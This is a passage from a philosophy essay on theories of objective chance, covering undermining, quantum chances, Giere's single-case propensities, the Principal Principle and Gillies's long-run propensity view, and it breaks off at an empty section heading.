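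If laws of nature make the statements true, and those laws supervene on the history of the world, then future events indirectly help fix the present chances. Ismael places Lewis's own theory of chance in this group. If the statements are true independently of everything that ever happens, the argument doesn't apply. But a frequentist who says this has given up the main attraction of frequencies, which is that one can find them in the world by counting.

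What Ismael calls the brute propensity view, whose leading defender is Giere, avoids the problem entirely. It treats a propensity as a real quality with no necessary connection to frequencies, so the frequency in even an endless run of trials could differ from the propensity. Two worlds could have exactly the same history and different propensities. A present propensity of 1/2 is therefore compatible with 250 further "ups", or 260, or 500.

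In *Chance and the Structure of Modal Space*, Kment shows that undermining arises whenever some fact depends on future chancy events and also helps to determine the present chances, so it isn't confined to theories that tie chances to frequencies. One of Kment's cases assumes that a table could have had slightly different parts, but must keep at least two-thirds of its original ones. A carpenter tosses a coin. If it lands heads, he makes a table from pieces A, B and C. If it lands tails, he tosses again, and makes a table from B, C and D if the second toss lands heads, or from C, D and E if it lands tails.

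Suppose he ends up using B, C and D. He could have made the same table from C, D and E, and before the tosses the chance of this was 1/4. If he had used A, B and C, he could not have made the resulting table from C, D and E, because the two sets share only one piece, so the chance would have been 0. The chance before the tosses thus depends on how the coin later lands. Kment takes this as a reason to doubt the theory of tables, because it is very implausible that the present chances could themselves be a matter of chance.

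### Necessary connections

Ismael's test assumes that there are no necessary connections between distinct things. Hume's followers accept this, but people who believe in causal powers usually don't. They may hold, for example, that an electron's charge is by nature a power to repel other electrons. If so, two electrons side by side, with nothing else acting on them, move apart in every possible world. The electrons' present charge and position would then limit what the world could be like a moment later, and the test would wrongly count charge as extrinsic.

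Rejecting the assumption doesn't help a frequentist much. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes a second definition from Lewis, on which a thing has its intrinsic properties in virtue of the way that it, and nothing else, is. According to actual frequentism, an electron has a chance of 1/2 in virtue of 1,000 results, 999 of which belong to other electrons. By Lewis's definition that chance is extrinsic, whether or not there are necessary connections. Actual frequentism also uses later results to explain the chance, but a power is supposed to explain those results.

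The range of possible futures doesn't depend on Hume's principle either. If each of the remaining 500 trials has an independent chance of 1/2, then every sequence of results is possible, because every sequence has some chance. If the present chance were instead a power that forced exactly 250 of the remaining electrons to give "up", the trials would not be independent, because after 250 more "ups" the next electron would have to give "down".

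Eagle makes a related objection to theories that define a propensity by long-run frequencies: if a few early results were changed to "up", other results would have to change to keep the frequency right, so the trials aren't independent. This is true if the sequence is finite and we hold the chance fixed. But an actual frequentist needn't hold it fixed, and can say that the chance would have been higher if more electrons had given "up". In an endless sequence, a few early results make no difference to the limiting frequency.

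The assumption causes more trouble for some propensity theorists. D. H. Mellor held that a chance of 1 behaves like necessity. On his view, if an electron has a propensity of 1 to give "up" in an upcoming measurement, it can't give "down". That present propensity rules out some futures that Hume's followers would count as possible, so it isn't intrinsic by Ismael's test. A propensity of 0.999 rules out nothing and could pass. It would be very odd for propensities to be intrinsic at every strength except 0 and 1. A propensity theorist can avoid this by denying that a propensity of 1 guarantees its outcome, as the brute view requires, or by accepting necessary connections. Accepting them seems more natural for anyone who already thinks of propensities as powers.

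### Expectation values

Ismael's main concern was quantum mechanics. Suppose an electron is certain to give "up" along one axis, and physicists measure it along another, at an angle θ to the first. The chance of "up" is cos²(θ/2). If they score "up" as 1 and "down" as −1, the expectation value, or average score weighted by the chances, is

cos²(θ/2) − sin²(θ/2) = cos θ

An ordinary arrow of length 1, tilted at an angle θ to an axis, extends a distance of cos θ along that axis. The expectation value is also cos θ, so it looks very much like a value the electron already has, although each measurement gives only 1 or −1.

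On the orthodox interpretation, an electron has a definite spin along an axis only if it is certain to give a particular result when measured along that axis. For other axes, the theory gives only chances and expectation values. A complete description of the electron's intrinsic state would therefore list its permanent properties, such as mass and charge, the results it is certain to give, and the expectation values for everything else. Ismael quotes Paul Teller, who regarded expectation values as the closest quantum analogue of classical values. But if chances are underminable, much of this list isn't intrinsic to the electron.

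Actual frequentism has a further problem, because a frequency in a finite number of trials is always a ratio of whole numbers. When θ is 45°, the chance of "up" is (2 + √2)/4, or about 0.854, which is irrational, so no finite class of electrons could have exactly this frequency. A frequentist would have to round the frequencies or turn to infinite sequences.

One reply is that expectation values describe intrinsic properties indirectly and aren't intrinsic properties themselves. Something in the electron causes its chancy behaviour, and the number 0.707 describes that cause by the results it tends to produce. Ismael finds this reply consistent but unattractive, since it explains what quantum mechanics is about in terms of "measurement", which has no precise mathematical meaning. The reply also conflicts with the orthodox interpretation, whose defenders deny that any more direct description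 of the electron is possible. This conflict isn't a problem for people who reject that interpretation for other reasons.

Another option is to accept brute propensities, or truths about unperformed trials that don't supervene on history. Chances could then be intrinsic. Ismael thinks this is uncomfortable for scientifically minded philosophers, who were often drawn to frequencies because they distrusted such metaphysics.

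Ismael finds a third option the most natural, though it amounts to denying that any chance exists distinct from epistemic probability. Suppose half of the systems that resemble A in every way we can ascertain will collapse into a certain state, but only a quarter of those that resemble B will. On the epistemic reading, giving A a chance of 1/2 and B a chance of 1/4 records what we can infer from our information about each, without adding a property to either.

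We can define the chance of an event as its probability relative to a full description of the system's history and the laws of nature, so it need not depend on anybody's opinions. It is then how confident someone who knew all of that, but nothing about the future, should be that the event will happen. On this definition, two systems that are otherwise exactly alike, under the same laws, must have the same chances, whereas their chances could differ if they were brute propensities.

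On the epistemic reading, there is no reason to expect a chance to be intrinsic, so the conflict over intrinsic properties disappears. The chance may still depend on a class of events, however. Something has to determine the right probability given the system's history and the laws. If that is the share of similar systems that collapse, or laws that themselves depend on such shares, then the probability still depends on other trials.

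### What the quantum state describes

Physicists have a similar debate about the quantum state, which they use to calculate chances. Leifer (2014), in *Is the Quantum State Real?*, asks whether the state corresponds to a real property of an individual system ("ontic") or only represents someone's knowledge ("epistemic"). Frequentists can ask the same question with "statistical" in place of "epistemic".

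Leifer illustrates the difference with an ordinary particle that is one metre to the right of some origin and moving right. We could count it as a member of a group of particles that are all on the right, some of them moving left, or of a group that are all moving right, some of them on the left. Each group has its own probability distribution, but the particle's physical state is the same in both. Neither distribution can be an intrinsic property of the particle, because nothing about the particle determines which group we should use.

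In 2011 Matthew Pusey, Jonathan Barrett and Terry Rudolph proved that, on certain assumptions, quantum states can't overlap like this. Their simplest example uses two separately prepared particles. Each is in one of two quantum states, such as "up" along a vertical axis or "up" along a horizontal one, so there are four possible preparations. A joint measurement on the particles has four possible results, each of which has a chance of 0 for one of the preparations.

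Suppose a particle's physical condition is sometimes compatible with either quantum state. If the two particles' conditions are independent, sometimes both will be compatible with either state, and the pair could have come from any of the four preparations. The measurement must still give a result, but each possible result should never occur for one of those preparations. So no physical condition can be compatible with both quantum states. The argument's weak point is the assumption of independence. Leifer explains that without auxiliary assumptions of this sort, the quantum state may still be epistemic.

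Even if the quantum state is a real property of an individual system, the chances need not be. The state might be intrinsic to an electron while the rule that turns states into chances depends on how electrons behave throughout history. This would be a version of Ismael's first option, with the quantum state as the underlying property. The theorem can't exclude this view, because Pusey, Barrett and Rudolph use probabilities for measurement results without saying whether those probabilities are frequencies, propensities or something else.

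The theorem also does not refute Ismael's epistemic reading of chance. Pusey, Barrett and Rudolph targeted epistemic views that treat the quantum state as incomplete knowledge of a system's *present* condition. On Ismael's reading, someone may know that condition perfectly and be uncertain only about the future.

Leifer concludes that quantum probabilities need a more objective status than classical ones only if the quantum state is ontic, so it may be wise to settle first whether it is.

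### Can evidence bear on a brute propensity?

Ismael stays neutral about whether we should give up intrinsic chances or chances that supervene on history. Many philosophers have thought that undermining counts heavily against the latter. John Bigelow, John Collins and Robert Pargetter argued for this using a principle described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. It holds that an event with a positive chance must happen in some possible world with the same past *and the same present chances*. In the electron example, if the chance of "up" is 1/2, exactly 260 further "ups" have a chance of about 0.024. But actual frequentism implies that the chance of "up" was 0.51 in every world where that happens. A frequentist can reject the principle, though the principle seems easier to believe than frequentism.

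Eagle, by contrast, considers being underminable a merit in a theory of chance because it makes chances responsive to evidence. He cites Ismael's 1996 paper in support, but Ismael argues there that undermining is widespread and has consequences for intrinsic properties, not that it is desirable. Eagle himself argues that single-case propensities are "radically insensitive to evidence", since any frequency is compatible with any propensity.

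If 250 of the first 500 electrons have given "up", an actual frequentist who knows that there will be 1,000 trials can *deduce* that the chance is between 0.25 and 0.75. Someone who believes in brute propensities can deduce only that the chance is neither 0 nor 1, and on the strictest version of that view cannot deduce even that.

But evidence doesn't have to work by deduction. Suppose we want to know whether the propensity for "up" is 1/2 or 3/4, and 10 of the first 20 electrons give "up". If the trials are independent and the propensity stays the same, this record is about 18 times as likely on the first hypothesis as on the second:

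(1/2)²⁰ / [(3/4)¹⁰ × (1/4)¹⁰] = (4/3)¹⁰ ≈ 17.8

With 250 "ups" in 500 trials, the factor is (4/3)²⁵⁰, more than 10³¹. The propensity could still be 3/4, but nobody should take that possibility seriously.

Eagle also argues that brute propensities are superfluous. A complete description of a world would have to list every event in it as well as the propensities, and once the events are listed, it is hard to see what the propensities would add. A propensity theorist can answer that a list of events leaves out what would have happened in other trials, and why the actual trials had the frequencies they did. This is unlikely to persuade someone who thinks a good summary of the events already contains everything true in such explanations.

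In his later article for the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Eagle makes a milder claim about evidence. If frequencies didn't constrain our beliefs about chances, we could keep any opinion about a chance whatever happened, and statistical inference would be a mystery. He suggests that the constraint comes from the Principal Principle, since hypotheses about chances then lead us to expect some frequencies more than others. The calculation above relies on the same step, the assumption that someone who supposes the propensity is 3/4 should expect "up" to degree 3/4. Lewis doubted that a believer in brute propensities could explain why they should.

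## Why a tendency in a single trial should guide belief

The argument from undermining doesn't apply to a brute propensity, because a brute propensity is compatible with any later run of results. But people want to know chances so that they can tell what to expect, and it isn't clear what they should expect from a tendency that is compatible with any results.

### Giere's theory

The American philosopher Ronald Giere published his theory of single-case propensities in 1973. Hoefer (2016), in *Objective chance*, attacks the theory but considers Giere's version the clearest. He thinks Popper was confused about where propensities are located and how they relate to long-run frequencies.

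Suppose a silver atom is about to pass through a magnet that will deflect it either up or down. On Giere's theory, each physically possible result has a certain weight, such as 0.89 for "up" and 0.11 for "down", and these weights are the propensities. They obey the ordinary rules of probability and belong to this trial, whatever other atoms do. In 1976 Giere wrote that a propensity theorist need not explain what the weights are, "because it cannot be done".

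The theory works best for trials that happen only once. Suppose a laboratory builds a device, sends one atom through it and then scraps the device. An actual frequentist has the same trouble here as with the coin that someone melts down after one toss, but Giere can say that the chance of "up" was 0.89, whichever way the atom went. Eagle explains that the physical features behind a disposition contribute the same thing to a single result as they would to each result in a long series.

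People ordinarily think that a single event can have a chance of its own. Lewis observed that we take a radioactive atom to have a certain chance of decaying within the year, whether or not similar atoms exist. "Like it or not," he wrote, "we have this concept." Miller goes further in *Single-case probabilities*, where he considers the propensity theory the only existing objectivist account that makes proper sense of single cases.

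A claim about one trial can also be a scientific claim. Giere, in *Testing Theoretical Hypotheses*, holds that the simplest kind of scientific hypothesis is that one particular system fits a certain model. Geologists have only one Earth to study, and models of natural selection would be respectable even if life existed only on Earth. This is a fair answer to people who find single-case propensities unscientific, although geologists have a huge amount of evidence about the Earth, whereas the scrapped device produced only one deflected atom.

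For Giere, as for Popper, the evidence for a propensity is the frequency of outcomes in similar trials. Giere thinks that no data can establish or refute a theoretical hypothesis with certainty, and he refuses to assign probabilities to hypotheses. He uses probability to measure how reliable a test is. Suppose physicists plan to send 1,000 atoms through a magnet and to reject the hypothesis that the propensity for "up" is 1/2 if fewer than 450 or more than 550 go up. If the trials are independent and the propensity is 1/2, the chance that they will reject the hypothesis by mistake is about 0.14%. If the propensity is 0.6, the chance that they will fail to reject 1/2 is about 0.07%.

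### What a chance of 0.4 amounts to

Hoefer asks how a world where a result has a primitive chance of 0.4 differs from one where its chance is 0.55. The difference can't be in the frequencies, because if chances are primitive, the two worlds could have identical histories.

He compares chancy laws with ordinary ones. Part of the content of Newton's law of gravity is clear, because it describes how bodies actually attract each other. It is harder to explain what we add when we claim that they *must* do so. A law that gives a result a chance of 0.4 seems to lack the clear part, because it doesn't imply that 40% of actual trials have the result, or even that any of them do.

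The number doesn't measure a degree of possibility, since a result with a chance of 0.4 isn't twice as *possible* as one with a chance of 0.2. Both are simply possible. Nor can the number mean that about 40% of trials would have the result if someone repeated the trial many times, because a long series could turn out differently. We could say instead that a frequency near 40% is very *likely*, but then we have to explain what "likely" means. If it refers to another propensity, the same question arises about the series of trials.

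Hoefer concludes that claims about primitive chance have no clear content. Elliott Sober, who believes in objective probabilities without analysing them, would reply that physicists can't define mass in simpler terms either, but understand it through its role in their theories. Hoefer finds the comparison unconvincing. People can judge many masses roughly by hand, and physicists can measure mass in several ways that agree with one another, which is evidence that there is something there to measure. We can measure chances only by counting results in what we hope are repetitions of the same set-up. Hoefer grants that physicists can now also calculate some chances from quantum states, and that this strengthens the case that those chances are objective.

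Sober's reply seems to show that a term can have meaning without a definition. But a body's mass and the force on it together imply how fast it will accelerate, whereas a propensity of 0.4 implies nothing about what will happen, whatever we add about the present situation. If "propensity" gets its meaning from its role in physics, much of that role is to guide physicists' expectations, and this is what the critics want explained.

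### Many futures, one history

Several philosophers have tried to explain the numbers by counting possibilities. In Storrs McCall's version, reality is like a tree, with the past as its trunk and the possible futures as its branches. The chance of a result is the proportion of branches on which it occurs. Suppose each trial has three branches and two lead to "up", giving it a chance of 2/3. After three trials there are 27 branches, 20 of which contain at least two "ups". After 300 trials, more than 99.9% of the branches contain between 170 and 230 "ups".

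Bas van Fraassen raised what he called the horizontal-vertical problem for proposals like this. The proportions come from cutting across the tree horizontally, but actual history is a single path up it. We want to know how often "up" will occur along that path. Some branches contain no "ups" at all, and the count doesn't show that ours isn't one of them. Knowing that every branch had an equal chance of being ours would help, but then we would be relying on chance to explain why the count matters.

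Giere's weights have the same problem. He used them partly because chances can be irrational numbers, which require infinitely many possible futures, and ordinary proportions are undefined in infinite sets. But a set of futures having a weight of 0.999 is still a fact about the whole range of possibilities, only one of which will be actual. Van Fraassen asked how and why beliefs about chance should shape our expectations. He called this "the fundamental question about the concept of chance" and thought that metaphysical theories of chance had no answer to it.

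### What the law of large numbers leaves out

The law of large numbers doesn't explain why a high chance of "up" is a reason to expect "up" in a single trial. By this law, the frequency in a long series of independent trials will very probably be close to the chance. But "very probably" here means only that the series with matching frequencies have a high combined chance. Expecting one of these series for that reason already assumes that a high chance is a reason to expect something.

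Hoefer remarks that a bare number attached to a result gives us no reason to treat it as a probability rather than as 1 minus a probability. Suppose a device has a propensity of 0.9 for heads and 0.1 for tails, and 100 trials are independent. The sequences with at least 80 heads then have a total propensity of more than 0.999. If we swap the two numbers and multiply as before, the sequences with at most 20 heads have a total weight of more than 0.999. The theorem holds equally for both sets of numbers, so it can't be the reason everyone would expect mostly heads from this device.

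The same goes for the test with 1,000 atoms. Its error rates are themselves chances, and the physicists may run the test only once. If they trust the result because the chance of error was 0.14%, they are already letting a chance guide their beliefs about a single case.

*Beyond the Magical Thinking Behind the Principal Principle* (2015) discusses people who donate part of their liver. Between one and five donors die for every 1,000 transplants. A surgeon with many patients can think of this risk as a rate, but a donor takes it only once. According to the article, the surgeon's favourable odds are not the donor's, and probabilities become useful only when we bundle many one-off risks together.

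Bundling doesn't remove the difficulty. Peirce saw that a gambler can't be certain his results will match the probabilities even when he takes all his bets together. If each donor has an independent 0.3% chance of dying, the chance of more than ten deaths among 1,000 donors is only about 0.03%. The surgeon will rightly ignore that possibility, but is still relying on a high chance about a single group of donors.

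### Lewis's demand

In 1994 Lewis challenged anyone who believes in chances that have no analysis. He didn't mind if they posited what he called "unHumean whatnots", but he objected to their calling one "chance" before they had shown that knowledge of it could constrain rational belief.

Ned Hall replied in 2004 that primitive chances are an extra ingredient of reality. He held it to be a basic conceptual truth that knowledge of chances constrains belief. If Hall is right, the Principal Principle is part of what we mean by "chance" and doesn't need a derivation. Lewis's earlier work gives this some support. When he introduced the principle in 1980, he called the answers to his questionnaire "undefended" and hoped readers would find them obviously right.

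Hoefer calls Hall's reply theft rather than honest toil. He compares it to settling whether minds are physical by declaring it a conceptual truth that they aren't. The complaint seems justified, at least in part. Suppose a company sells a lotion under the name "sunscreen". By definition, sunscreen protects skin from the sun, but this is no evidence that the lotion does. It may likewise be true by definition that a known chance of 0.89 calls for a degree of belief of 0.89. Someone who posits weights with no further nature still has to give us a reason to think that those weights are chances. (Mellor, whose theory Salmon (1979) examines in detail, also ties chance to warranted belief by definition, but leaves open what feature of the world does the warranting.)

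Hall could say that the lotion has ingredients we can investigate, whereas nothing more basic underlies a primitive quantity, so explanation has to stop there. That makes his position consistent but doesn't give a sceptic any reason to adopt it. Hoefer also objects that if the Principal Principle supplies the whole content of a claim about chance, a claim that seemed to be about a silver atom turns out to be about how people ought to think.

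### Whether the rivals do better

Defenders of propensities can point out that nobody else has a satisfactory derivation of the Principal Principle. *Beyond the Magical Thinking Behind the Principal Principle* finds that Bayesian theories and theories based on laws also lack one. Eagle (2004), in a review of a book by Richard Johns, agrees with Johns that no existing interpretation of probability meets every requirement. An adequate interpretation would give probabilities an objective physical basis, define them for single cases, and explain both how we discover them from frequencies and why they constrain belief.

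Actual frequentism fails less badly than some other rivals. Suppose someone knows that 890 of 1,000 atoms will go up, and has no reason to treat any atom differently from the rest. If she believes of each atom, to the same degree *x*, that it will go up, then she expects 1,000*x* atoms to go up. She knows that this number is 890, so *x* must be 0.89. An actual frequentist can therefore derive the right degree of belief from the frequency, given the further premise that she should treat the atoms alike. That premise isn't a truth of logic, though, and people rarely know the total in advance.

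No parallel argument works for propensities. Someone who knows only that each atom has a propensity of 0.89 to go up can also treat the atoms alike, but this leaves *x* undetermined because any number of them might go up. She could get 0.89 by assuming that about 890 will go up, but she would need the Principal Principle to justify that assumption. Everyone needs some unproved premise, but the propensity theorist has to assume more. Frequentists, however, have to accept undermining, and they can't give the scrapped device a chance of 0.89 based on its one trial.

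### Rejecting hypotheses that make the data improbable

A more practical defence is that scientists test propensities as they test other theoretical quantities, by rejecting hypotheses that make the observed data extremely improbable. We then have reason to accept propensities because they explain frequencies. Nina Emery, whom Hoefer discusses, argues that a high chance of upward deflection explains why most of the silver atoms in an experiment have gone up. She stipulates that the atoms that go up don't differ in any hidden way from the others. If the chance doesn't explain the pattern, nothing does, and we would have no reason to expect the next atom to go up, although we do expect it to.

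Hoefer asks us to imagine that 97% of the atoms go up when the chance is supposedly 89%. In 1,000 independent trials, the chance of at least 970 "ups" would be less than 10⁻¹⁹, so any physicist would reject the figure of 89%. That figure would also explain the results poorly, and Hoefer thinks we can't say why using only the bare idea of a primitive chance. A chance of 89% explains a frequency of 89% better than it explains a frequency of 97% because it leads us to expect the first and not the second, and that expectation again relies on the Principal Principle.

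Someone who shares Giere's reluctance to assign probabilities to hypotheses might reply that scientists reject hypotheses by a rule of practice, which requires much less than the full principle. It might be enough to disregard any outcome, specified in advance, whose chance is below one in a billion. We have to specify the outcome in advance because each particular sequence of 100 fair tosses has a chance below 10⁻³⁰, and one of them must occur. Together with the law of large numbers, this rule yields definite predictions about long series of trials, which physicists can check.

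This rule is probably the best answer to the charge that claims about propensities have no bearing on actual events. It has no proof, but it is hard to see how anyone could do statistics without something like it. But it does not help someone who will bet only once on an atom with a propensity of 0.89 to go up. Neither result is improbable enough to disregard, so the rule permits any degree of belief in "up". To recommend 0.89, a believer in single-case propensities has to go back to the full Principal Principle and accept it without a derivation.

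## Propensities as properties of repeatable conditions

Giere attributed propensities to single trials, and then could not derive what someone betting on such a trial should believe. Long-run propensity theorists instead attribute them to conditions that can recur, such as throwing a certain kind of die onto a hard table. On their view, a propensity is a disposition of those conditions to produce each outcome with a characteristic frequency over many repetitions. They therefore deny the first premise of the argument against propensities, that a propensity belongs to the conditions of one trial. They can agree with the critics that chance depends on a class of trials, because repeatable conditions already determine a class.

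### From Popper to Gillies

Popper had said that a propensity appears both in single results and in long-run frequencies. Giere developed the first idea. Ian Hacking developed the second in *The Logic of Statistical Inference* (1965), which made the term "chance set-up" familiar. For Hacking, a chance set-up is a device or part of the world on which someone could carry out trials, each with exactly one of several possible results. The long-run frequency of each result is a physical disposition of the set-up, like the fragility of a glass, so a coin-tossing machine has it even while idle.

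Hacking treated the long-run frequency as a theoretical quantity rather than defining it as the limit of an endless sequence. On his account, we understand it through the axioms of probability and the principle that data support one hypothesis over another if they are more probable under the first. By this principle, ten "ups" in 20 trials support a propensity of 1/2 over one of 3/4.

Donald Gillies has a more detailed theory, which Suárez (2014), in *A Critique of Empiricist Propensity Theories*, considers the most accomplished of the empiricist theories, those that aim to make statements about propensities directly testable. Gillies holds that some repeatable conditions have a propensity to produce, in a long but finite series of repetitions, frequencies roughly equal to the probabilities. Because the match need only be rough, he avoids the problems that odd numbers of tosses and irrational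 chances pose for finite frequentists.

### When to count a probability as refuted

No finite frequency strictly contradicts a hypothesis about a propensity, so Gillies has to explain how data can count against one. Von Mises defined probability in terms of frequency. According to *Gillies' Philosophical Theories of Probability, Chapter 7* (2014), Gillies rejects the operationalist view behind this definition, that scientists must define their terms by observations or measurements. In an earlier book, he instead links probability to frequency through Popper's idea of falsifiability. Scientists adopt a rule for when to treat a probability statement as refuted, even though the data don't strictly contradict it.

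The rule resembles an ordinary significance test, like the one with 1,000 atoms. The experimenter chooses in advance a range of results whose total probability, if the hypothesis is true, is below some small figure, such as 5%, and treats the hypothesis as refuted if the result falls in that range. For 10,000 tosses of a supposedly fair coin, the range could be fewer than 4,902 or more than 5,098 heads, which has a probability of about 4.9% if the coin is fair.

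Gillies also requires the results in the rejected range to be improbable compared with the most probable result, because low probability alone doesn't justify rejecting a hypothesis. Exactly 5,000 heads in 10,000 tosses of a fair coin has a probability of only about 0.8%, yet nobody would take it as a sign of bias.

With this rule, Gillies can explain stable frequencies and the failure of gambling systems, as Popper also hoped to do. Under the rule at the 5% level, the frequency of heads for a fair coin may differ from 1/2 by up to about 0.1 in 100 tosses, 0.01 in 10,000 and 0.001 in a million. If the tosses are independent, the ones right after a head are also independent tosses of a fair coin, so the same limits apply when a gambler bets only on those.

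Both explanations require independent trials, and Gillies makes this an axiom. Under this axiom, we may treat n repetitions of an experiment as one larger experiment and find its probabilities by multiplying those for the separate repetitions. This is plausible only if the description of the conditions includes how far apart the repetitions are. Readings from a meter with a sticky needle may have to be an hour apart. In a study of whether forty-year-old men reach 41, the men should come from roughly the same period, because death rates change from one century to another.

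### A bet on one throw

To make propensities testable, Gillies gives up what Popper originally wanted, a chance of 1/6 of getting a six on one throw of a fair die among thousands of throws of a loaded one. On Gillies's theory, the conditions of that throw have a propensity to produce sixes about 1/6 of the time, but the throw itself has no such propensity. Suárez reports that Gillies treats the probabilities of single events as subjective.

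The three chances of dying given for the runner don't conflict, because each belongs to a different set of conditions and none belongs to the runner himself. One insurer can use the figure for smokers who run, and another that knows about his heart murmur can charge more, without either being wrong about an objective chance of his death.

This is less of a loss if we rarely need objective chances for single events. Kyburg (2002), in *Don't take unnecessary chances!*, argues that we can almost always account for single-case uses of probability in other ways, and that we need propensities only in theoretical contexts.

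Suppose someone has to bet on the result for one of 1,000 silver atoms, under conditions with a propensity of 0.89 for "up". She can reach a degree of belief fairly close to 0.89 without the full Principal Principle. If she disregards the possibility of fewer than 850 or more than 930 "ups" (a probability below one in 10,000) and believes in "up" to the same degree for each atom, that degree must lie between 0.85 and 0.93. Giere could reason in the same way. But this reasoning requires a rule for disregarding improbable totals, as well as the other 999 atoms. If the laboratory scraps its device after one atom, a long-run theorist can still say that the conditions had a propensity of 0.89, but it is unclear how this bears on the atom that went through.

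### What becomes of the three kinds of dependence

A long-run propensity belongs to a kind of trial, so the dependence of chance on the kind of trial is no objection to a long-run theory. People still have to choose between rival descriptions of the conditions, but this choice determines which propensity they use, and all of the propensities may be real.

Gillies assumes that repetitions are independent. When the results of trials affect one another, he therefore has to count the whole group of trials as one repetition, as Popper did with the sticking meter. A run of machine B is then one repetition, and so is the measurement of one singlet pair.

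Gillies can also avoid dependence on the pattern of outcomes. Later trials may lead physicists to reject a hypothesis about a propensity, but they don't make the propensity what it is, just as later thermometer readings don't make a room warm now. Suárez, however, thinks Gillies's rule commits him to ascribing propensities to actual, and therefore finite, sequences, so that the theory faces the familiar problems of finite frequencies. If this were right, electrons that physicists haven't yet measured would help to fix the present propensity. But a quantity need not be identical with the results used to test it. If a propensity were the actual frequency, Gillies would hardly need a rule for refuting claims about it, because experimenters could find it by counting outcomes.

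### A fair die that always lands on six

If actual frequencies don't fix a propensity, it must be a disposition to produce frequencies that may never appear. Rosenthal (2006), in *Karl Popper’s Propensity Interpretation of Probability*, objects that this makes the account circular. Solubility is a disposition to dissolve, and a lump of sugar does dissolve if someone puts it in water under normal conditions. A fair die, by contrast, may produce any sequence of results. The probability of ten sixes in ten throws is (1/6)¹⁰, or about one in 60 million, the same as for any other particular sequence. Balanced sequences are much more probable as a group, but the die doesn't have to produce one, even if the throws never end.

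A fair die would very probably, but not certainly, land on six in about 1/6 of a long series of throws. According to Rosenthal, Popper explains probability by a disposition, and then needs probability to explain what it is a disposition to produce.

Gillies's rule offers a solution, because an experimenter can apply it using only the numbers that the hypothesis assigns to the possible results, without knowing beforehand what those numbers mean. The rule then gives them a meaning in practice by determining which results count against the hypothesis.

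This seems enough for testing propensities, but not for saying what they are. Suppose 20 laboratories each toss a fair coin 100 times, and call it biased if it gives fewer than 40 or more than 60 heads. There is about a 51% chance that at least one will be wrong. "Refuted" therefore can't mean "false", and the rule doesn't specify what makes a statement about a propensity true. The obvious reason to follow the rule is that it seldom leads to mistakes, which is another statement about probability. Gillies can reply that scientists also test other theoretical claims whose terms they can't define. But in those cases they can usually say what can't happen if the claim is true.

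### Endless sequences

Some long-run theorists might hope to avoid the circularity by making the long run infinite and requiring the frequency in it to equal the probability. This comes close to Reichenbach's hypothetical frequentism. Eagle thinks long-run theories are best understood as relying on infinite runs, although Gillies tries to do without them.

One problem is that a limiting frequency depends on the order of the results. Rearranging 0, 1, 0, 1, … as 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 1, … changes the frequency of ones from 1/2 to 1/3. Eagle argues that if we insist on the order in time, the frequency depends on when the trials happen, which isn't part of the conditions that produce the results. It is also unclear what could determine the order of trials that never take place.

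Alan Hájek makes a similar point with a coin tossed on a train that travels back and forth. Ordered by time, the results are heads, heads, tails, over and over, so 2/3 are heads. Ordered by place, from west to east, they alternate between heads and tails, so half are heads. Vervoort (2026) replies in *A unified interpretation of probability* that frequentists are concerned with real experiments, whose results come one after another in time, and that such a regular series must come from some mechanism.

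Ordering the tosses in time doesn't remove every difficulty. Eagle points out that a fair coin could land tails, then heads and tails, then two heads and a tail, then three heads and a tail, and so on. The limiting frequency of heads would be 1, even though the coin would land tails infinitely often. Or the coin could produce runs of 1, 2, 4, 8, … heads, each followed by an equally long run of tails. Heads would make up about 2/3 of the results at the end of each long run of heads and exactly 1/2 at the end of each run of tails, so the frequency of heads would have no limit. If the tosses are independent, each of these sequences has probability 0, but so does every other infinite sequence.

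Limiting frequencies also violate the usual axiom that lets us add the probabilities of infinitely many exclusive outcomes. If every trial in an endless series gives a whole number that has never come up before, each number has a limiting frequency of 0. These frequencies add up to 0, but some number comes up every time, so they should add up to 1. In *Relative Frequencies*, van Fraassen rejects the limiting-frequency interpretation outright, but defends Reichenbach's view that the statistical theories of physics make claims only about actual frequencies.

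### What a chancy coin would do

Richard Jeffrey raised a more basic difficulty in 1977. If nobody tosses a chancy coin, there is no fact about how it would have landed, because it might have landed either way. The same seems true of an endless series of tosses that never takes place, so there is no fact about what the frequency of heads would have been.

A long-run theorist can reply that a general claim may be true even when the details are open. We might not know who would win if a country reran a close election, but we would know that the winner would be on the ballot. Eagle considers this reply but thinks a problem remains, because nothing about a fair coin excludes an endless run of heads in the way that election rules exclude a winner who isn't on the ballot. If something did exclude such a run, what could happen in one trial would depend on distant trials, and Eagle's earlier objection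 that the trials aren't independent would apply.

However, the frequency of heads can approach one half without later tosses compensating for earlier ones. If a fair coin lands heads on its first 20 tosses, the expected share of heads in 10,000 tosses is (20 + 4,990)/10,000, or 0.501, and it gets closer to one half as the number of tosses grows. Gillies can therefore keep the tosses independent, so long as he doesn't claim that the right frequency *must* appear. But he then has to say that it very probably will, which is again open to Rosenthal's objection.

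Eagle also asks how a disposition could be active over a long run without being active in each trial. It would be strange for a property of a whole series of coin tosses to push the frequency of heads towards 1/2. The simplest answer is that the coin's shape and the way it is tossed contribute to every result, and these contributions produce the frequencies. But anyone who gives this answer has nearly returned to single-case propensities.

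### Whether the disposition adds anything

In 1974 Kyburg objected that the dispositions in propensity theories "fail to add anything to" hypothetical frequentism. This objection seems most damaging to long-run theories. A hypothetical frequentist says that 1/6 of the throws of a die would be sixes if the throws went on forever, and a long-run theorist says that the conditions are disposed to make 1/6 of the throws sixes. Anyone who thinks that a disposition is just a fact about what would happen, so that "soluble" just means "would dissolve in water", will see little difference between the two claims.

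Eagle, though he criticizes propensity theories, thinks Kyburg misses how propensities help to explain frequencies. If someone asks why 1/6 of the throws would be sixes, a long-run propensity theorist can point to the symmetry of the die and the manner of throwing. A hypothetical frequentist can mention these too, but they aren't part of what the frequentist means by the probability. Gillies is further from hypothetical frequentism than most, because he accepts that conditions with a propensity of 1/6 can produce a different frequency even in a very long run.

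Suárez uses this explanatory role to argue against Gillies, asking why the propensity should belong to a sequence if the die, thrower and table explain the frequencies. Suárez thinks long-run theorists want the advantages of both frequencies and single-case propensities, and end up with the problems of both. The best reply is to stop attributing propensities to sequences. Suárez notes that Gillies sometimes attributes them to the repeatable conditions instead, and the rule for refuting probability statements does not seem to require attributing them to sequences.

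### Flights and springs

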